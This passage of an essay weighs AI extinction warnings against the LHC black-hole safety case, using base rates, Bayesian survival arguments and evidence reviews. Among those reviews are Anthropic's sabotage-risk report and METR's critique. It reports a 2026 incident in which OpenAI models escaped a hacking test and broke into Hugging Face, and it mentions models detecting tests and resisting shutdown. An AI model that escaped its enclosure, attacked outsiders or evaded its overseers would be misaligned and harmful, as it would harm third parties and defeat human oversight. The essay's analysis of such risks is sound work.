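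*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction. It presents evidence about separate abilities that could help a system undermine control, but this evidence does not show that any current system could cause a full loss of control.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed whether 19 studies of eight worrying AI properties, such as strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, measured what they claimed to measure and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They describe their findings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". Two of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute,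 which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the modest verdict does not look like advocacy.

Such ratings depend on the rater's judgement in a way that the age of a white dwarf does not. One example is the rating for situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test questions as tests. Uuk and colleagues, whose evidence stops at systems from mid-2025, rate the property "weakly implausible", partly because a model may just be remembering a published test. They add that a more generous rater would have reached the opposite verdict.

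Some researchers do publish numbers. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI models on an index that combines misaligned motives, harmful abilities and evasion of monitoring. The scores run from 0.06 to 0.17, which the researchers consider too low to enable loss of control. These are positions on a scale the researchers built, so a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17 per cent chance of disaster.

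Developers also assess their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by planting security flaws in code or manipulating decisions. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", based partly on monitoring, security controls and audits that look for dangerous goals. This verbal rating covers one model under particular safeguards, so it is a much smaller claim than CERN's, and Anthropic did not claim that advanced AI in general is safe.

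METR (2026), an outside group that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the sabotage report and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR reviewed another Anthropic assessment from the same month, on the risk of AI automating research and development, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low".

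These ratings can change quickly. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) says that Anthropic's report of 14 August raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A news story on the share-trading site Webull adds that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. Physicists also had to redo part of their analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider, but that collider is decades away, and AI companies release new models every few months.

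### What the missing limit changes

In 2008, people who could not follow the mathematics still had a good reason to trust the physicists. The physicists had published a calculation, hostile readers had gone through it, and nobody had found a mistake that revealed a serious danger. LeCun may be right that AI will not escape human control, but he has no calculation behind the claim for critics to check. The collider case therefore gives no reason to defer to him, even if every AI researcher agreed with him. A sceptic can argue that experienced researchers have good judgement about their own field, but that argument needs separate support, such as a record of accurate predictions. People who defer to Hinton need the same support.

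But the missing limit is not evidence that the risk is large. Even if advanced AI were perfectly safe, there would be no record of earlier civilisations that built it and no theory that predicts its behaviour, so the limit would still be missing. Since its absence is about equally likely whether or not the danger is real, it should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Nobody has calculated an upper limit on the chance that the internet will end civilisation either, and few people worry about that.

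METR's criticism of Anthropic likewise removes a reason for confidence in the "very low" rating but does not reveal a danger.

Without such a limit for AI, people lack the means to settle their disagreement about the risk. The LHC calculation gave people reasons to reach nearly the same estimate, whether they had started at 10 per cent or one in a million. For AI, people who start that far apart can examine the same tests and keep most of their original opinions.

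### The demand for testable claims

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that the warnings are not scientific claims. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried in September 2026, she said scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be wrong, so that they do not turn into religious arguments. The same story compares the prediction of extinction with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars within five to seven years. Anyone can test that promise by checking whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander, and it has neither.

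The collider warning met Khlaaf's standard better than most AI warnings do. It implied that cosmic rays should have destroyed the old white dwarfs, but astronomers still observe them. Only a version like Plaga's, in which a black hole inside a star would be too faint to notice, avoided this test.

The claim that AI will kill everyone within ten years can only be tested directly by waiting. Some of the claims behind it can be tested now, such as that models will resist being shut down or copy themselves to other computers. The results sometimes favour the sceptics. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for their copies.

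Khlaaf's objection still has force. Uuk and colleagues hold that weak results from current systems do not disconfirm the theoretical argument, since the danger may appear only in more capable ones. This is logically right, but it means that no test of an existing system could count against belief in the danger unless those who hold it specify in advance how capable a system must be before the feared behaviour should appear.

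### One chain and many routes

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects that the mechanism is vague. He told CNN that making a lethal virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can collapse the whole thing. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already public, he said, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the materials. Xing calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He accepts that in conversation but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates.

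Nate Soares replied in the same story that these details are beside the point. The AI he worries about would not need to take over existing nuclear weapons, because it could start "from almost nothing" and produce its own, or something more advanced. He has a point, since a beginner at chess can predict losing to a grandmaster without being able to name the moves. But the beginner knows that the grandmaster exists and is trying to win, while Soares has to argue that such an AI will exist and will try to defeat humanity. Chess also depends only on thinking, whereas killing eight billion people would also take laboratories, materials and time, and Xing doubts that intelligence alone can supply them.

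Jacob Coxon partly concedes this point. After his resignation he wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *How AI could put humanity at risk*. That article, by two Associated Press reporters, lists several very different feared disasters. AI could set off a nuclear war, somebody could use it to design a pathogen, or a system could pursue a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paper clips, until there is no room left for people. The article also mentions a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, but that would cause billions of dollars of damage, not extinction.

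Some of these routes look closed for now. The research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that safeguards in command systems at present prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though this could change if governments brought AI into the decision. Khlaaf adds that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, so Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's facilities, had to arrive on a USB drive. RAND took the danger of engineered pathogens more seriously, but it pictured people carrying out the attack.

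The black-hole scenario required every step in a single chain to hold, and physicists could calculate or observe something about nearly every step. If AI could lead to disaster by several routes, closing one would leave the others open. With ten independent routes, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk would be about 9.6 per cent, and closing one route would reduce it only to about 8.6 per cent.

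This arithmetic can also overstate the risk. The length of the list depends on how inventive people are, and the routes are not independent. Most of those that involve loss of control need an AI that is both far more capable than people and indifferent to them. If nobody ever builds such a system, none of those routes is possible.

Sceptics can also reply that each route to an AI catastrophe has many points where people could stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call these points checkpoints, and their examples include the decision to build a superintelligence, the automation of the whole economy and the chance to switch the system off. They doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a system much cleverer than people might talk or trade its way past them. Steven Pinker's advice on the malevolent computer, "don't build one," suggests that the decision whether to build it is a more promising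 checkpoint.

Checkpoints make a calculated limit harder to obtain, however, because they depend on human choices, whereas governments have no effect on whether a black hole keeps its charge. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike by leaving out any attempt to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product. Two people who agree completely about the technology may therefore give very different probabilities of disaster because they disagree about politics.

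### Estimates without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly attack the probabilities given for AI extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing it from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. AI extinction has no past cases and no reliable model, so only judgement remains, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

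Their best evidence is the spread of answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The high specialists' estimates were at least 100 times the low superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds, although they had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so. The participants' written reasons contained speculation instead of quantitative models, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

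A good record on other questions would not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor changes only one forecast in a hundred, and it barely affects the score even then. Reliably telling the two forecasters apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the average estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who already fear AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

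Breaking the forecast into steps does not solve the problem, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps adds no information about them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates used conditional probabilities to estimate a risk of about 1.6 per cent that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. He warned that the average misleads when the uncertainty in the steps covers several orders of magnitude. If, for example, a disaster takes five steps and each has a chance somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent, the chance of all five lies anywhere between one in 100,000 and 59 per cent.

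Low estimates have the same defect as high ones. A person who gives one in a million has no reference class, theory or record of forecasting extinctions, and neither does a person who gives 10 per cent. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the blog that carried it, Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Englander did not see how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so poor. He could also have pointed to their remark that a 15 per cent chance of doom is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts their own threshold near 0.015 per cent.

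### Where the burden lies

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in a footnote. They argue that anyone who wants policies that restrict freedom has to defend the high estimates used to justify them. They see no need to examine why the risk might be underestimated until somebody proposes restrictions because the risk is low. The blogger daveshap argues more bluntly in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* that anyone who says AI will probably kill everyone has made an extraordinary claim and has to prove it.

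This is a reasonable rule for governments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a ban on releasing AI models would restrict many people who reject this one. But a burden of proof is a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A government that declines to restrict AI for lack of evidence has not found that AI is safe, just as an acquittal for lack of evidence does not establish innocence. Sceptics who conclude from the burden of proof that the danger is negligible have skipped the kind of analysis that CERN's physicists did. The German constitutional court put the burden on the LHC's opponents, who had not met it, but by then Giddings and Mangano had already assumed the worst about the collider and worked out what would happen.

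Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepted this but asked that the policies also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

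## What the collider's safe operation proves

People who cite the collider against AI warnings seldom mention white dwarfs. They say that the machine ran and the Earth is still here, as the online commenter did who took the years since 2009 as proof that the experts had been right. But "the physicists were right" can mean at least three things:

- the collider did not destroy the Earth;
- the probability that it would do so was very low;
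- the physicists' reasons for calling it safe were sound.

Nobody disputes that the Earth survived. Its survival gives much less support to the other two claims than people tend to assume.

### What survival adds

Suppose, for illustration, that in 2008 someone thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the LHC was dangerous, meaning that it had a 1 in 10 risk of destroying the world, and a 99 per cent chance that it was harmless. In 10,000 worlds matching this opinion, the machine would be dangerous in 100 and would destroy the Earth in 10 of those. Of the 9,990 worlds where people see the LHC run safely, 90, or about 0.9 per cent, would have a dangerous machine. This person should therefore lower the estimate only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

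The likelihood ratio is the chance of surviving a dangerous machine divided by the chance of surviving a harmless one, which here is 0.9. If someone was certain of doom, the ratio is zero, and a safe run refutes them completely. If the feared risk was one in a million, the ratio is 0.999999, and a safe run barely changes the odds that the machine is dangerous. The serious critics of the LHC's safety case, such as Plaga, were worried about a small residual risk, so the safe run does little to settle their dispute with CERN.

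Surviving a repeated risk is stronger evidence of safety than surviving it once. If the 1 in 10 risk applied anew each year the collider ran, ten safe years would lower the estimate from 1 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. This holds only if any damage would be visible by now.

A safe run is even weaker evidence that the physicists reasoned well. RHIC ran safely for five years without revealing the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in its safety case. In the example from Ord and colleagues, a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. With those numbers, a safe run lowers the chance that the argument was flawed from 0.1 per cent to 0.0999 per cent.

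The LHC did not test the steps of Giddings and Mangano's argument either, because each step is about what a black hole would do after the collider had made one, and as far as anyone can tell it has made none. The case for trusting those steps is almost the same as it was in June 2008. The experts' calculations therefore strongly support a sceptic who says they were right about the LHC, but the outcome adds only weak support.

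### Predictions that failed

The collider's safe operation did prove some people wrong. *The LHC could spell doomsday in 9 days* (2008), posted on the space blog Astroengine on 1 September, mocked an Indian news site for a headline that warned of doomsday on the day of the switch-on. The news site attributed the fear to "scientists" but quoted only Otto Rössler. *Physicists Collide with Doomsayers* (2008), published on the day of the switch-on, reported that Rössler had said the world would end within four years. If he did, his prediction had failed by September 2012.

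In his own writing, Rössler made a claim that was harder to test. In a post for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, he gave about five years as the minimum time the Earth would last if the LHC made black holes, so the Earth's survival past five years doesn't refute him.

Around 2011 Steve Nerlich, a board member of the Lifeboat Foundation, wrote on its blog that there must be a "statute of limitations" on the claim that the LHC might destroy the Earth, since it had been operating for three years. Robert Houston, a critic of the collider, replied that it had been colliding protons for less than two years. He added that Rössler's estimate was 50 months to 50 years, and that three German physicists who defended the LHC had calculated 27 years for one scenario in a draft but cut the passage from the published paper. Counted from the first collisions in November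 2009, Rössler's range runs from January 2014 to 2059.

Nerlich then asked what evidence would change the critics' minds. Houston wanted a neutral panel to show that the chance of catastrophe was below one in a thousand trillion, a figure he took from a book by Martin Rees, and he did not name any observation that would persuade him. People may reasonably demand such proof before they approve an experiment, but no length of safe running could have met his demand.

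The collider's sixteen years of safe operation are no evidence against the slow-growth scenarios that Giddings and Mangano examined. With three extra dimensions, a stable black hole would release only about 10 gigawatts even after billions of years of growth, a four-thousandth of the heat that flows out of the Earth's interior. For evidence against such slow growth, the physicists turned to the ages of white dwarfs and neutron stars.

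### What only survivors can see

The small drop from 1 to 0.9 per cent also depends on treating survival as ordinary evidence. But if the LHC had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so people who look back always find that they survived, however large the danger was. Some people conclude from this observer selection effect that survival is no evidence at all, which would leave the estimate at 1 per cent.

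That seems too strong for the LHC. People were already alive in 2008, before the collisions began, and could say in advance that they had a 90% chance of surviving a dangerous machine and were certain to survive a harmless one. Their survival is therefore slight evidence that the machine is harmless. In any case, the difference is only a tenth of a percentage point.

Observer selection matters much more for the distant past, when nobody was there to make a prediction. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a simple model of a huge volcanic eruption. Let P be the probability that the eruption happened and Q the probability that our species would still exist if it had. People today should then expect to find traces of the eruption with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, they will find traces only about 9 per cent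 of the time. The deadlier the event, the smaller Q is and the less likely people are to find traces of it. They will never find traces of an event that always prevents people from existing, however often it happens.

The same problem affects the simplest form of the cosmic-ray argument, which starts from the Earth's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth could have survived through extraordinary luck even if a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years.

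They avoided this problem in two steps. They first looked at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. Astronomers would have noticed if any of the planets from Mercury to Neptune had shrunk to a black hole, and none has. The planets seen crossing in front of other stars have not imploded either, and plenty of stars are more than 10 billion years old. These observations limit how often black holes or strangelets destroy planets or stars, and our own luck in surviving does not distort those limits much.

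This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, because a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would expand at the speed of light and nobody could see it destroy anything before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles strike at random and destroy a typical region once in a time τ, the chance that a region is still intact after time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times more likely to last 5 billion years than 9.1 billion, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, whereas the Earth formed fairly late.

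To set a limit, they multiplied an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each period by e^(−t/τ), which gives the formation dates that observers would find for any value of τ. If τ were below 2.5 billion years, a planet formed as late as the Earth would be so unusual that they could reject such values with 95 per cent confidence, and they could reject values below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

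Based on the Brookhaven report, they then assumed that nature causes any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Dividing one in a billion by a thousand gives a risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

Adrian Kent, who had criticised the Brookhaven report, objected to this argument in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He pointed out that the factor e^(−t/τ) makes sense only if the catastrophe can prevent a planet from forming as effectively as it destroys an existing one. A black hole, an asteroid or a supernova can't ruin a planet that hasn't formed yet, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about those dangers. Kent was right, and in the longer version of their paper Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and use the late-formation argument only for vacuum decay,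 which would wipe out a region whether or not it contained planets.

Kent also disputed the last step. On the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven physicists had shown only that nature causes such disasters ten times as often as their machine, which would make the limit one in ten billion. He did not think even one in a trillion was obviously small when the loss would include all future generations.

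Tegmark and Bostrom's natural dangers include a "hostile space-colonizing robot race" from elsewhere, but they excluded disasters that become possible only when people develop a particular technology, such as nuclear annihilation or engineered microbes. AI made on Earth belongs with the excluded disasters. We can't observe any natural experiments with it elsewhere in the universe, so the only record is our own short one, in which we have always survived.

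### When the AI question might be settled

CERN started high-energy collisions at the collider on 30 March 2010, and anyone could count the years from then. But AI companies release one model after another, each usually somewhat more capable than the last, and nobody can name the day when the feared system will start running.

Some warnings carry dates. Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for the ten years from September 2026. In reply, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, told readers of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) not to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030. If humanity is still alive in 2031, he will have been right, but that alone will not refute Coxon or Hubinger.

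The same survival calculation applies here. Suppose someone today thinks Hubinger's 10 per cent and a sceptic's one in a thousand are equally likely to be correct. If humanity is still here in September 2036, that person should favour the sceptic by about 53 to 47. Ten years of survival would settle very little. Marcus denies that machines are trying to take over now or will any time soon, but he expects they will presumably become superintelligent eventually, so the argument would go on.

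Narrower forecasts can be checked sooner. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a 2022 debate about a failure Marcus had noticed in OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. They could not work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, and the psychologist Steven Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did it easily. This supports Alexander's view of how fast AI improves, and it weakens the case of any sceptic whose confidence rests on AI staying weak. It is little evidence of what a much stronger system would do.

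CERN did not change the LHC because of Wagner or Rössler, so nobody can argue that their warnings saved the Earth. AI companies do change their plans, and the journalist Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Even if a long time passes without disaster, people who gave warnings will credit decisions like that one, sceptics will say the caution was unnecessary, and survival alone won't show who was right.

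### Crying wolf

Some sceptics think the warnings about AI are already being tested and proving wrong. At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the newspaper's technology columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem". People were starting to discount their predictions, he said, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was describing the public's reaction, and he may well be right about it. daveshap himself concludes that the warnings are proving wrong. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. The laboratories did not stop, daveshap writes, and "nothing bad happened either".

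The usual reply is that the warnings concerned later and stronger systems. Whether this defence is fair depends on what each person warned about. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in five to twenty years. His range runs until 2043, so nothing that companies released in 2024 or 2025 could show him wrong. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as fake news, so the model's harmlessness is no evidence against a warning of extinction. The 2023 letter was a request for time to work on safety. A person can support a pause because of a modest risk, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

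Uneventful AI releases are evidence against warnings that covered the released systems. Suppose someone in 2023 had given every new model stronger than GPT-4 a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that estimate were right, the chance of releasing twenty such models without a disaster would be about 36 per cent. Someone who thought all the models harmless would have been certain of that record, so twenty quiet releases would favour the second person by nearly three to one. If the first person had expected trouble only from systems that outperform people at nearly everything, both would have predicted the same record, and it would favour neither.

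Most real warnings lie in between, because people who fear future systems usually expect some signs of trouble on the way. If models grew much stronger and never stepped outside their instructions, that would count against the warning even though the feared system did not exist yet. The reply about later systems also gets weaker over time, because once AI passes a level of ability without harm, nobody can keep citing that level as the dangerous one. Someone who always moves the danger to the next model is in Houston's position, holding a fear that no safety record could count against.

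The list of released models is also limited evidence that AI is safe. A company may withhold a model it finds too risky, as OpenAI did in September 2026, so the released models are partly a selection of those that seemed safe. Models can also cause trouble during testing, before they are released.

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an October article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, lists years of warnings from the industry, including mass job losses, "unimaginable" dangers and loss of control. Jones adds, "None of that has come to pass." Whether he is right about loss of control depends on how one reads an event from three months earlier.

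### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped during a test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Singal adds that the company learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it.

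People who already feared AI, including Coxon, saw this as an early, small example of what they had predicted. Singal links it to their old argument that a machine can do great harm without malice if it has a goal and too few limits on how it pursues that goal. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, gives a similar explanation in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. He says that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless trained not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to impose safety controls on their own.

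Others saw careless engineering. Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Alan Woodward: "Was this really running amok? No." Ball reports that Melanie Mitchell, who blames poor security, says the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. But an off switch protects people only when they know they need to use it, and OpenAI did not know.

Some critics of the industry thought OpenAI had played the incident down. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" because it presented a break-in as a partnership between the two firms. Ball also objects to the language used about the incident, because words like "rogue" shift responsibility from the company to the software.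 Both want people to blame OpenAI, and neither needs to believe that AI could cause extinction to think the incident was serious.

The accounts agree on most of the facts and are less opposed than the headlines suggest. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that experts found gaps in security and monitoring as well as in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

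The incident counts against some sceptics' claims. In 2025 daveshap called AI "highly corrigible", meaning easy to correct, and dismissed the known failures as artificial experiments with no real-world counterpart. Hugging Face is a real company, and the models attacked it without its consent. But the incident is much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. The models were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them in a hacking test, with their usual safeguards off. Careless companies would produce incidents like this whether or not a later system could kill everyone, so the likelihood ratio for extinction is probably only slightly above 1.

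A sceptic's comparison of the incident to the LHC's helium leak in September 2008 would be only partly fair. The bad electrical connection behind the leak played no part in anyone's account of how the collider might destroy the Earth, whereas an AI system leaving its enclosure and acting against outsiders while nobody is watching is an early step in the feared sequence. The later steps, in which such a system resists its makers and overpowers them, did not happen in July.

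## How much one false alarm says about another

In the track-record version of the collider argument, the LHC is one entry in a long list of warnings that turned out to be false. To use the list against AI warnings, a sceptic has to explain why they belong on it and estimate how much it lowers the chance that a new warning is true. Many people skip both steps and just name one old fear.

### Arguing from one example

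Scott Alexander criticized this habit in an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, prompted by a Twitter thread about people who had once worried about coffee. People kept telling him about some danger that others had feared and that never arrived, usually overpopulation or global cooling, and concluding that AI would not be dangerous either. Alexander parodied the argument by imagining he had heard of someone who wrongly believed that halibut were not fish. It would not follow that AI is a kind of fish, and he could not see why the coffee argument was any better.

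Alexander looked for a sounder argument behind the comparison. People might mean that most technologies turn out well, but they argue the same way from global cooling, which is not a technology. They might mean that the world never ends, but the fears of overpopulation and cooling were about a great many deaths, not everyone's, and the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS did kill people on that scale. Or they might want to remind listeners of other needless panics. Alexander replies that they would then have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and people have ignored plenty of dangers, including tobacco and lead in petrol.

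The parody is a little unfair. Fears about coffee and AI are both predictions that something new will do harm, so how often such predictions fail is relevant to AI. The coffee example could therefore be evidence, but its strength depends on how the speaker chose it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that 90 per cent of warnings are false or that only 50 per cent are. If the speaker drew a warning at random and it turned out to be false, the listener could raise the probability of the higher figure from 50 to about 64 per cent. But a speaker who looks for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the example should not change the listener's mind. People who bring up the LHC generally chose it because the warning was false, which makes it weak evidence about AI.

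Alexander noticed that he had accepted the same kind of argument from his own side. Stuart Russell tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But experts have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Rutherford's mistake refutes only claims of complete certainty, which few people make.

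### What a run of false alarms is worth

A long list is better evidence than a single example, and a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an idea of how much better. The rule estimates the chance of an event from nothing except how often it has happened so far. For alarms, it is

chance that the next alarm is true = (true alarms + 1) / (alarms + 2)

If none of the past alarms was true, the chance that the next one is true is 1 in 3 after one alarm, 1 in 12 after ten, and 1 in 52 after fifty, or about 2 per cent.

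To derive the rule, let r be the share of alarms in a class that are true, and suppose at the start that every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given r, the chance that n alarms in a row are all false is (1 − r)ⁿ. The average value of r, weighted by this chance, is 1/(n + 2). If half of all alarms were true, a single alarm would be false half the time, but ten false alarms in a row would happen only about once in a thousand tries, so a long run of false alarms almost rules out high values of r.

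The rule gives 1 in 3 after a single false alarm mostly because it starts at 1 in 2 with no alarms at all. Hardly anyone thinks that half of all warnings of doom are true. Someone who started at 1 in 100, and held that estimate as firmly as if it rested on a hundred past cases, would move to 1 in 101 after one false alarm. The collider also makes little difference at the end of a long list. Adding it to forty-nine other false alarms lowers the rule's estimate from 1.96 to 1.92 per cent.

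The rule also assumes that the new alarm is of the same kind as the old ones, that the share of true alarms stays constant over time, that the cases are independent, and that true alarms are as likely to be recorded as false ones. Lists of failed predictions violate all four assumptions to some degree.

### Which record to count

Laplace's rule estimates a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class that turned out a given way. The estimate depends heavily on which cases go into the class.

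The narrowest class that includes the LHC scare is fears about colliders, which has two members, the scares over RHIC and the LHC. Widening the class to fears that a physics experiment would destroy the world adds a third. During the Second World War, scientists building the atomic bomb worried that it might set off a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the writer Pearl Buck recalled Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, saying he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe later denied there had ever been such a probability, because ignition was "simply impossible".

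AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected that case with four others in which scientists considered whether their own research might be catastrophic. The others are the 1970s fear that gene splicing might create deadly germs, the RHIC particle collider, the dispute over whether messages sent into space might attract hostile aliens, and AI. The dispute about aliens remains unsettled and AI is the case in question, which leaves three to compare with AI.

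Popular prophecies form a larger class. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) traces the predictions of technological doom that have gripped the public since the First World War. Before AI, people expected new weapons to end civilisation, then nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource exhaustion, pollution and global warming. Civilisation has survived all eight so far.

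Other classes of warning have a very different record. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher who had not chosen only false alarms. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

| Reference class | Settled cases | True alarms | Estimate by Laplace's rule |
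|---|---|---|---|
| Fears about colliders | 2 | 0 | 1 in 4 |
| Fears that a physics experiment would destroy the world | 3 | 0 | 1 in 5 |
| Scientists' fears about their own research | 3 | 0 | 1 in 5 |
| Popular prophecies of technological doom since 1918 | 8 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| Warnings about technology and health, 1948–1971 | 31 | 18 | 19 in 33 |

The AI warning shares something with the cases in every row, and no statistical rule identifies the right row. A sceptic who picks the popular prophecies overlooks that some leading AI researchers believe this warning. Someone who uses Mazur's list to support the warning is comparing extinction with the effects of pesticides and drugs. Narrowing a class makes its cases more alike but leaves too few of them to count for much.

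The rule gives the next collider a 1 in 4 chance of destroying the Earth, which is not a credible estimate because the rule ignores other knowledge. Physicists are confident that colliders are safe because of cosmic rays, old stars and theory, and the safe record of two machines adds almost nothing to that confidence.

People who take the AI danger seriously care most about the class of warnings made by a field's own leaders, but examples are hard to find. At Brookhaven and in the bomb project, the scientists who investigated the danger judged it negligible before anyone ran the experiment, whereas Hinton and Bengio have not concluded that about AI. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the closest comparison is with the scientists who built the atomic bomb and then feared that such weapons might end humanity. That danger was real but has not struck, so it is neither a false alarm nor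 a disaster that came true. If no case in the class is settled, the rule gives only its meaningless starting value of 1 in 2.

Mazur also compared the features of true and false warnings. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of press hype made no difference. Judged by source, the collider alarm looks weak and the AI alarm looks better, although the AI alarm comes from interviews, open letters and surveys as well as research. Judged by whether other warnings were in the news, the AI alarm does badly in 2026, when warnings about AI appear almost daily.

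### How true alarms drop off the lists

People usually compile lists of failed predictions to make a point, which affects what they include. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* covers only scares its writers considered unfounded, so readers cannot learn from it how often health scares are unfounded.

Collecting only false alarms can greatly lower an estimate of the chance that the next warning is true. Suppose that 30 of every 100 warnings are true. Someone who gathers fifty false ones and applies Laplace's rule will get 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. Someone who picks fifty warnings at random will have about fifteen true ones, and the rule will give 16 in 52, or 31 per cent. Both apply the rule correctly to the same history, and their estimates differ because they chose the warnings differently.

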